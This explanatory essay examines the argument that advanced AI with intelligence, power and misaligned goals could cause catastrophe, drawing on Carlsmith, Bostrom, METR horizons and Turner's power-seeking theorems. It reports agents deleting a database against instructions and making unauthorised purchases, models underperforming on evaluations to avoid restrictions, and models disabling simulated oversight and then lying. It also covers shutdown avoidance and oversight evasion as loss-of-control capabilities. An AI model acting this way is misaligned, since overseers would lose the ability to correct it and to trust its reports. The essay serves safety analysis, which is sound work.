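# Intelligence and Power Combined: How an AI Could Carry Out a Catastrophic Plan

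## What the argument says: intelligence, power and harmful goals

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an advanced system could cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. One common argument for this worry focuses on intelligence, which lets a system find a strategy that would work, and power, which lets it carry the strategy out. A system would need both to cause a catastrophe. If it worked out how to take over a country's electricity supply but had no connection to anything outside its own computer, it could not act on the plan. Without the ability to plan, a system connected to the grid might cause a blackout, but it would not stop engineers from restoring the electricity. Even a system with both intelligence and power would not cause a catastrophe unless it also pursued a goal that harms people.

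In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found little consensus on how likely this is. A small group treats extinction as the default result of advanced AI. Others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying, and some doubt that the risk is large enough to justify studying it. The three philosophers advise readers to take the arguments as attempts to make the conclusion plausible rather than to prove it.

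### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that achieve a goal across many kinds of situation, and power means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition. If intelligence meant success in achieving goals, a very intelligent system would have power by definition, and nobody would need to argue for the connection. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, similarly defines intelligence as a loose cluster of cognitive abilities such as planning, learning, deducing and remembering, and expressly leaves out broader notions like "achieving objectives".

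An agent is a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a system's intelligence, how strongly a goal directs its behaviour, and its affordances, which are the actions and resources available to it for affecting the world. The paper illustrates affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, and so is awake but almost completely paralysed. Such a person may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

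The example simplifies the illness. Many patients can still move their eyes, and they can spell out sentences with a helper who reads the movements. Even limited communication with one cooperative person gives them a way to act, and the same is true of software. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) still has some affordances, because it can interact with its human operators.

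Permissions are what a system is authorised to do with its affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, illustrates the difference with a social media site. A system may be able to access the site and read posts but lack permission to publish them, or it may have permission to publish but no access to the site. Problems arise when a system's affordances exceed its permissions. Two incidents in the report show this on a small scale. An AI system on the coding platform Replit deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but the agent bought it, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before any irreversible step. In both cases, the limit was only an instruction or a trained habit, and nothing in the software enforced it.

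How much an AI system's action matters also depends on the importance of the systems it interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing platforms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this criticality and lists it beside access and permissions. Effective power combines all of these factors. It is what a deployed system can actually cause, given its abilities, its means and the resistance it meets.

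A misaligned goal is one that differs from what the system's developers or users intended. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. A trading program that misjudges a share price while trying to make money has made a mistake, but it still has the goal its designers intended. A misaligned system is more like a capable employee who steals from the firm. Such goals can come from a badly chosen reward in training. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game and learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Misaligned goals can also come from training that covers too few situations. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them when no monsters were left.

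Neither of those systems hurt anybody, so a goal can be misaligned without being harmful. A goal can also be harmful because a user intended the harm. The argument mostly concerns unintended goals that would do great damage if a system with enough power pursued them.

### Four combinations of intelligence and power

A locked-in patient can be very intelligent but has little power. An AI system would be in nearly the same position if it solved hard scientific problems inside a sandbox, for operators who checked every answer before using it.

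A pathogen, by contrast, has no model of the world and makes no plans, but it can kill millions. Nuclear contamination is similar. It is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it does not try to outwit the people cleaning it up. Simple software in charge of something important also has power without much intelligence, and the deleted database is a small-scale example. Carlsmith thinks this kind of harm is easier to limit, because a system that does not seek power can do only what its existing power allows and won't resist people who step in to correct it. This is less reassuring the more power the system starts with. *The Loss of Control Playbook* rejects putting AI in direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

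A household thermostat has neither. It switches a heater on and off, and Carlsmith lists it, along with bottle caps and forest fires, as something that does not plan.

The human species is the clearest existing example of intelligence combined with power. Carlsmith points to the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as works that no other animal could produce, and he credits them to human cognitive abilities working with inherited culture and technology. An AI system would also combine the two if it outdid the best human researchers, hackers and strategists and had money, internet access and people willing to act for it. It need not have this power from the start. An operator who connects a sandboxed system to the internet greatly increases its power without changing its intelligence.

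### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in a chapter published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008 that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of Albert Einstein, when they should think of the difference between humans and mice. He said that people who see guns and money as rivals to intelligence forget that human intelligence created both.

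Yudkowsky also saw that this argument was incomplete. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not mean the future will contain any. Inferring what a system will do from what it could do leaves out motive. One of his examples, as given in LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, is the claim that a powerful enough AI could overwhelm human resistance and wipe out humanity. He adds the missing premise in brackets: "And the AI would decide to do so."

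Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave a reason to expect the motive even when the goal sounds innocent. His example was a chess-playing robot, which without special precautions would resist people who tried to turn it off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) restates the case and adds that the robot could use more computing power, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. This argument is an early form of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

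Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined claims about intelligence, power and harmful goals into one argument. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, shows a superintelligent system gaining control of all of Earth's resources. It supports this outcome with the system's exceptional abilities, instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might not be benevolent. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a system would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its own goals, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might abandon a bad goal. Bales and colleagues doubt this, because many people with general intelligence have endangered large parts of humanity and never reformed.

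### Carlsmith's properties and premises

Carlsmith's report is the most explicit version of this argument. He relies less than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI abilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world, and he avoids modelling AI systems as maximising a mathematical utility function. He concentrates on systems with three properties.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy. The system can still be worse than people at other tasks.

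*Agentic planning* means that the system has objectives, uses a model of how the world works to plan how to reach them, and acts on the plan. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this definition, but a text generator that writes a business plan on request doesn't unless it chooses its words to advance some objective of its own.

A system has *strategic awareness* if its models of the world show reasonably accurately what gaining or losing power would lead to. AlphaGo lacks it because it models only the game of Go. A system with strategic awareness could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

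Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The properties concern a system's intelligence and goals. He says that agentic planning assumes no particular opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may count. An APS system has the skills that tend to bring power, but it may so far have very little power.

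His argument then takes six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. He uses "disempowerment" to mean humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not anyone dies, and "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

| Premise | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Intelligence |
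| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Human choices, which give a system its first power |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, and that still look attractive to deploy. | Goals |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | Goals and power |
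| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Power |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | A judgement of value |

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole argument is the probability of premise 1, times that of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on down the table. In April 2021 Carlsmith put premise 1 at about 65% and the whole at about 5%, which implies a probability of roughly 8% that the other five are all true if premise 1 is. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. He calls the original estimate highly unstable and subjective. The figures are most useful for showing that he has much more doubt about what happens after people can build such systems than about whether they will ever be able to.

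### The Ur-argument

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) shorten the case to what they call the Ur-argument, which includes no date or probabilities. People can build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals (the premise they name Intelligence), and such systems will be extremely effective at pursuing those goals (Capability). Natural pressures push the systems to pursue power at the expense of humans, unless there are specific safeguards or the systems' goals happen to fit human well-being (Power-seeking). By default, neither condition will hold (Non-alignment). People will want to build the systems despite the risks (Incentive), and stopping them afterwards will be extraordinarily difficult (Superiority). The conclusion is an existential catastrophe.

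The premises line up fairly well with Carlsmith's, except at Capability, where the Ur-argument moves from being smart to being effective in a single step, without specifying the means. If a superintelligence were locked in, without means to act, the Intelligence premise would be true but the Capability premise would be false.

Levinstein and Rushing object that the word "power" covers different things. *Resource control* is command over what matters to humanity, including money, materials and other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. *Goal-robust power* is the ability to reach one's own goal even if circumstances change. If two travellers take a bus to the airport, the one with taxi money has more of this power, because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. An agent has *goal-agnostic power* if an observer who does not know its goal would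 still expect it to succeed. Carlsmith defines power as the type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives, which is closest to goal-agnostic power.

Any agent with a distant goal has reason to want useful resources, such as money for a taxi, but it can want them without seeking the resource control that a catastrophe requires. A system whose goal was to calculate the digits of π might gain more from a healthy economy that keeps improving its chips than from seizing the chip factories. But it might equally see humans as a threat to its survival, or need large amounts of a raw material that they need too. Levinstein and Rushing therefore stay agnostic about whether a system would seek control until someone specifies its goal, and they put the chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. The distinction between wanting resources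 and seeking control is real, but it is less sharp wherever people might interfere with the system, since a plan that is robust against people who can turn the system off already involves some control over them. Carlsmith's version of the argument is less ambiguous because it treats seeking power, doing so with large effects, and disempowering humanity as separate steps.

### The claims that must all hold

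To reach its conclusion, the argument needs each of these claims to be true:

1. Some AI system can find a strategy that would succeed in the real world, where people notice what is happening and respond.
2. The system is an agent: it selects actions because they serve its goal, and does more than describe plans when someone asks.
3. Its goal differs from what people intended, in a way that would do them serious harm.
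4. Gaining power at people's expense serves that goal better than the alternatives open to the system, such as trading with them.
5. People build and deploy the system anyway, because they discount the danger or fail to see it.
6. The system has the means that its strategy requires, or can get them.
7. Its effective power, after all the resistance it meets, is enough for a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover.

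The argument fails if any one of its claims is false, so critics and safety researchers can choose which claim to dispute or make false. Levinstein and Rushing question whether taking power would be the better option. Bengio and colleagues want to make the claim about agency false by building systems that explain the world but do not act in it. But the claims also support one another, so a successful challenge to one may not be decisive. A system without money or machines might persuade people to lend it theirs, and a military might give an AI system control of its drones before the system had tried to obtain them.

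## How intelligence finds a plan that works

For the argument to hold, an AI system must be able to find a strategy that succeeds even though people notice and respond. Finding one takes planning, and most planning is ordinary. Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to travel to New York, so they buy a flight, double-check when it leaves and wake up early to pack.

### The planning cycle

Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI agent to buy 10,000 electronic components by the end of the month. Its work falls into six steps.

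1. **Model the world.** The agent works out which suppliers have the component, how long shipping takes and who in the company must approve the payment.
2. **Generate candidate actions.** It could order everything from one supplier, split the order between three, or ask the engineers to accept a different part.
3. **Predict the results.** This includes how people will respond. A supplier who learns that the order is urgent may raise the price.
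4. **Choose.** The agent compares how likely each option is to succeed and how much a failure would cost. A cheap supplier who is often late may be a bad choice if a delay would stop the factory.
5. **Act.** It places the order.
6. **Observe and revise.** No confirmation arrives. The agent asks why, learns that the supplier's warehouse has flooded, corrects its model and looks for another option.

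The second and third steps quickly come to require a lot of computation. With ten options at each of a plan's 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Planners therefore divide a goal into smaller ones, drop unpromising options early and leave the details until they need them. A more intelligent planner spends less time on bad options and makes better predictions about the rest.

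### Strategic awareness and related abilities

The purchasing agent can do all this without considering its own position. With strategic awareness, it can also predict what would happen if its manager let it sign contracts alone or replaced it next week. Its goal determines whether it has any reason to act on those predictions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. These capabilities help with different parts of a plan.

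| Capability | What the system can do | How it helps a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Act on its own, make and carry out plans, delegate, use tools | Runs the whole cycle |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is in a test | Puts the system itself into its model of the world |
| Theory of mind | Infer people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Predicts how people will respond |
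| Deception | Systematically create false beliefs in others | Keeps people from responding |
| Oversight evasion | Get round or disable monitoring | Keeps people from noticing |
| Persuasion | Convince people to believe or do something | Adds actions that only people can take |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself | Lets a plan continue after a shutdown |

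The definitions describe only a system's observable behavior, so they apply whether or not the system is conscious. Experts disagree about which combination of these capabilities a loss of control would require, and at what level.

Some experiments already show models changing their behaviour in response to its expected consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* describes tests in which models scored lower than usual on an assessment of their abilities after the experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Because the experimenters told the models about this link, the result is weaker evidence that a model would work it out unprompted.

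In other laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. As of February 2026, such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or researchers detected it. A loss of control would require several of these abilities to work together in sequence over a long period.

### Errors in long plans

Long plans are difficult because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and errors at different steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from an error, will complete the plan with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. With 99% reliability per step, the probability is about 82% for 20 steps and about 37% for 100.

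These figures change a great deal if the agent can notice and repair its errors. If it gets a step right with probability *p* and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do damage, its effective reliability per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. For an agent that starts at 95%:

| Share of errors repaired | Effective reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
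| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| Four in five | 99% | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% |

Repairing four out of every five errors therefore helps as much as making only a fifth as many. Programmers rely on repair when they run tests after every change and fix whatever fails.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may get most of the steps wrong when it has misunderstood its task, and nearly all of them right when it hasn't. Its chance of finishing the plan can therefore be well above the 36% expected if errors were independent, even with the same average reliability per step.

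Other errors cannot be repaired. A secret plan, for example, may end the first time somebody notices it. If one error in five alerts people who then stop the plan, an agent that repairs every other error still has only an 82% chance of success. Trying again helps if failure has no lasting consequences, since three independent attempts with a 36% chance each give a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. But people who have seen the first attempt will usually be better prepared for the second.

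The *International AI Safety Report* found that in early 2026 AI agents still lost track of their progress on longer tasks, often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles and struggled to recover from basic errors.

### How long a task can AI systems complete?

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this with a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at that rate on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

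To find the horizon, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

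*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

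A model with a long 50% horizon can have a much shorter one at the reliability that a long plan needs. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon, so an 80% success rate (4 to 1) requires a task a quarter as long, and a 99% success rate (99 to 1) requires one about a hundredth as long. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. In practice, the odds fall at different rates for different models, and estimates far from 50% depend heavily on the shape of the curve. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by early 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

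The trend still points towards much longer tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or a little over two years if each takes four months and about four years if each takes seven. This assumes that the trend continues and that the measure still means the same thing for a year-long task. The second assumption is doubtful. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, all in software, where a model can often run its program and see at once whether it works. A plan to take power would also depend on people who react, facts they hide and results that take months to arrive.

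Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of a harmful plan. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does without this written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It puts the model's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had given a median prediction that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but it suggests that models can do more of their planning where developers cannot read it than the researchers had expected.

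### The limits of foresight

Some outcomes are very hard to predict, however good the planner is. In a chaotic system like the weather, small differences at the start grow into large ones. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely allows for about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by 20 days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. More intelligence and better instruments still help, but each extra day of foresight is harder to gain than the last.

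Hidden information is a different obstacle. A planner can't deduce a randomly chosen password, or whether an engineer keeps a spare copy of the company's data in a locked cupboard, however intelligent it is. It can prepare for the copy existing or not, or try to find out, but asking questions takes time and may attract attention.

A plan may also have to work against opponents who adapt or act unpredictably. If someone hides a coin in a randomly chosen hand, even a superintelligence will guess the right hand only half the time. Security guards can likewise patrol at random times. But people are bad at being random without a coin or a computer, so an observer with enough data may still find a pattern. Defenders also learn from attacks, and a bank that has caught one fraud can warn other banks.

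Slow experiments limit how quickly an AI could carry out a plan that needs new technology. Suppose a research project takes six months of thinking and 18 months of experiments, run one after another. A system that did all the thinking instantly would shorten the project only from 24 months to 18. To finish sooner, it would have to do fewer experiments, run some at the same time or replace some with simulations. Greater intelligence could help with each of these, but any experiment that required growing cells would still take as long as the cells needed to grow.

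A good planner allows for these limits by choosing a plan that works under many conditions, checking important facts before relying on them, and postponing some decisions until it knows more.

### Barak and Edelman's objection

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that an AI system would gain little from long-range strategy. They accept, for the sake of argument, that people will build AI systems with abilities far beyond their own in many fields, and that some could carry out strategies lasting years. But such a system would compete with people aided by "short-term" AI tools, which do work that somebody can check when it is finished, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. To take over, the system would need long-term planning itself to give it a large advantage over these people.

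Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI systems in every role, including chief executive. Both have excellent engineering, so the second can win only by having a better strategy. Barak and Edelman doubt that its strategy would be much better, because prediction errors grow the further ahead anyone looks, until an elaborate model does no better than a simple rule. They compare this with weather forecasting. They also compare it with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on moderately difficult questions, since simple rules are enough for easy questions and even sophisticated methods do no better than chance on the hardest.

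They also think that long-range strategy is hard for an AI system to learn. If it gets a reward only when a plan is complete, and any step may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as in the 20-step example. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return a company or a country to an earlier state.

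Part of their evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above it. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and the test may miss abilities that matter in business. In the same data, heads of larger companies scored higher than heads of smaller ones, which suggests that intelligence does help. Differences among people also provide little evidence about a system far outside the human range.

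METR's results do not settle the dispute either. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at software engineering and hacking, where others can test the work, so longer horizons on software tasks fit their prediction. Barak and Edelman would be wrong if AI systems also became much better than AI-assisted people at strategies that nobody can test in advance.

An AI system might not need such a strategy. It could pursue a distant goal through a series of steps, each short enough that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do it well, and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without forecasting the weather. Gains can also build up from one step to the next. Unlike a good weather forecast, money earned in January gives an advantage in February.

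Speed makes this approach more effective. A system that checks its plan every hour can correct a mistake before a committee that meets once a week has heard about it. Running many copies of the system also helps, because they could try different approaches at once and continue with whichever worked. Speed and scale let a planner depend less on predicting the distant future and more on reacting quickly to what has just happened, though they don't remove the limits of foresight.

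People with AI tools would also have speed and scale. Barak and Edelman suggest using the tools to produce far more software with mathematical proofs of its security, which could protect sensitive systems from hacking, so an attacker would not be certain to win. But a proof covers only the specified properties, and an attacker might exploit a hardware flaw that the proof did not cover. Defenders may also have to wait for a person to approve each response. If the AI systems guarding a network had misaligned goals, they might let the attacker in.

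## Why plans and means need each other, and why many goals favour gaining power

A planner can choose only among the actions available to it, and having more options helps only if the planner can tell good ones from bad ones. A small model shows how planning ability and available actions combine.

### Skill and options

Suppose a purchasing agent can order from *n* suppliers. Each supplier's offer has a value to the agent between 0 (useless) and 1 (ideal). The values are independent, and every value in the range is equally likely. The agent picks the best offer with probability *q*, which stands for its skill, and otherwise picks at random.

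A random pick is worth 1/2 on average. The best offer is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, because *n* random points divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point lies one gap below the top. The agent's expected result is therefore *q* × *n*/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *q*) × 1/2, which simplifies to

1/2 + *q*(*n* − 1) / (2(*n* + 1)).

| Number of options | No skill (*q* = 0) | Half skill (*q* = 0.5) | Full skill (*q* = 1) |
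|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

With one option, the result is 0.5 whatever the agent's skill *q*, and with no skill it stays at 0.5 however many options the agent has. Full skill and nine options give 0.9. More of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. An agent with half skill and 49 options still does worse than one with full skill and four options.

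The model leaves out most of what makes power hard to gain. Nobody resists the agent, getting extra options takes no money or effort, and no choice is ruinous, so even a random pick does moderately well. The model also treats options as independent, whereas nine real suppliers who rely on the same factory are closer to a single option. It treats skill and options as separate too, but in practice a clever agent finds suppliers that others miss, an agent with money can hire somebody to compare the offers, and a very long list makes the best offer harder to find. The values measure how good a result is for the agent, so a result of 0.9 may be good or terrible for everyone else.

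### Empowerment

Researchers have tried to measure an agent's means without first specifying its goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, started from the observation that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Players of the board game Othello likewise tend to do better when they have more moves available. But counting actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore measured how much an agent's actions can change what it later senses:

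empowerment = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is what the agent's sensors register when the sequence ends. *I* is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits that the sensor reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions *p*(*a*) over action sequences. In information theory this maximum is the capacity of a communication channel, so the definition treats the agent as a sender and its own sensors as the receiver.

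Suppose a robot faces a panel of eight buttons, and each button opens a different door that the robot can see. The robot's empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. If somebody disconnects the panel, its empowerment falls to zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over *N* distinguishable states provides log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Unreliable means give less empowerment. With two buttons that always work, the robot has 1 bit, but if the panel opens the wrong door 11% of the time, it has only about half a bit.

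Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, stress that empowerment measures an agent's potential influence, so a robot that never presses a button has as much empowerment as one that presses buttons all day. The 2005 definition assumes the agent chooses all its actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which the agent can see the result of each action before choosing the next. Even then, an agent with |*A*| possible actions at each of *T* steps can have at most *T* log<sub>2</sub> |*A*| bits of empowerment. With four actions and ten steps, the limit is 20 bits, however intelligent the agent is.

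Empowerment has two weaknesses as a guide to power over humanity. It counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of importance, so choosing which of eight lamps to light and choosing which of eight power stations to shut down both come to 3 bits. It also leaves out any influence the agent cannot perceive. Klyubin and his colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon, who may notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire without knowing it. Similarly, an AI system could have very little empowerment and still do great damage that its sensors cannot detect.

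### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and its actions affect which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number, and each reward function represents a possible goal. The measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is an average over many such goals:

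POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The agent is in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for being there. *V*<sub>*R*</sub> is the total reward the best possible behaviour would earn from that state, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

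Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An agent that people have shut down stays in one state forever, and its POWER is 1/2. If it can move freely between two states and stay in whichever is better, its POWER is 2/3. With nine states it is 9/10, the same as for the purchasing agent with nine options and full skill. How long the agent can stay in a state also matters. If it can't stay in one of its two states for more than a step at a time, its POWER falls from 2/3 to about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

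Unlike empowerment, POWER does not require choosing a number of steps. That choice can matter a great deal. Turner and colleagues give a simple environment in which an agent's empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

However, POWER assumes that the agent has perfect skill. For any given person, there is a policy under which they buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version that uses the best behaviour the agent knows instead of the best possible behaviour.

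They illustrate it with an environment that has five possible final states, two to the left and three to the right. Two of the states on the right are hard to reach because each requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With the same rewards as before, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. The environment stays the same, so the whole gain comes from knowledge.

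Knowledge also changes where the agent should go to gain power. An agent that knows only the easy states has more power on the left, where it can reach two of them, than on the right, where it can reach one, but a fully informed agent has more power on the right. Levinstein and Rushing similarly point out that a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if its owner can drive.

### Why the factors do not simply multiply

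None of these measures includes everything that determines a deployed system's effective power. In a schematic form,

effective power = *f*(abilities, means, resistance),

where the means include resources, the authority to act, and the help of people or other systems. More ability and more means usually increase the result, and more resistance reduces it. Nobody knows the exact form of *f*.

If the factors are multiplied, a zero in any one of them gives zero power. The option model gives some support for multiplying them, because the agent's advantage over a random choice is *q* multiplied by a term that depends only on *n*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), however, warns against using one multiplication for every kind of catastrophe. It lists capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as relevant conditions for a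 system that causes harm on its own initiative. But a person who misuses an AI system can cause severe harm even if the system has very little autonomy, and a formula that multiplied by autonomy would put that danger close to zero.

Multiplying the factors also hides how one can replace another. A system with money can pay for skills it lacks, and one with formal authority may not need to persuade anybody. The factors have no agreed units either. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and what society can control as a subtraction, but caution that this is only conceptual shorthand until someone defines both quantities on the same scale.

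### Why very different goals favour the same means

In the option model, going from *n* options to *n* + 1 raises the expected result by

*q* / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

This formula does not include the agent's goal. One agent might want to cure a disease, another to win at chess and a third to prove theorems. They would disagree about which options were good, but before seeing the options, each would expect the same benefit from having one more. Anything that adds options for almost any goal is therefore useful to all three.

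Money and computing power do this, and so does staying in operation, since an agent that people have turned off has no options left. The chess-playing robot would therefore benefit from all three. This is the basic case for instrumental convergence, but it doesn't cover every goal. Bales and colleagues point out that extra resources do little for an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

Under this formula, the benefit of an extra option is proportional to *q*, so a more skilled agent has more reason to gain options. The benefit also shrinks quickly as options accumulate. For an agent with full skill, the second option adds 1/6, the tenth adds 1/110 and the fiftieth adds 1/2,550. If the effort or risk of gaining each new option offset 0.01 of its benefit, this agent would stop at nine.

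This stopping point depends on the ceiling of 1. A system trying to calculate as many digits of π as possible could keep benefiting from more computers. On this argument, many agents have a reason to seek some power, but how much depends on their goals and on what they would have to give up to get it.

Some supposedly convergent subgoals may not be convergent. Bales and colleagues report Peter Salib's argument that an AI system might avoid improving itself if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor, because the successor might pursue something else.

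### What Turner's theorems prove

Turner and colleagues turned the intuition about options into theorems. They take a reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in state A, in state B, or shut down, and the three rewards are 3, 1 and 0. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is the best choice in the other four, or two-thirds of the cases. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the proportion rises to 99%.

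The general results work in the same way. One state offers at least as many options as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, after relabelling the states. Turner and colleagues prove that the first state then has at least as much POWER under most rearrangements of any reward function. Here "most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour the first state as favour the second. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal in the same sense.

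A further theorem shows that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time tend to end up in the parts of the environment that offer more final states or cycles. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, they tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads immediately to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Staying alive is therefore better for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's normal score.

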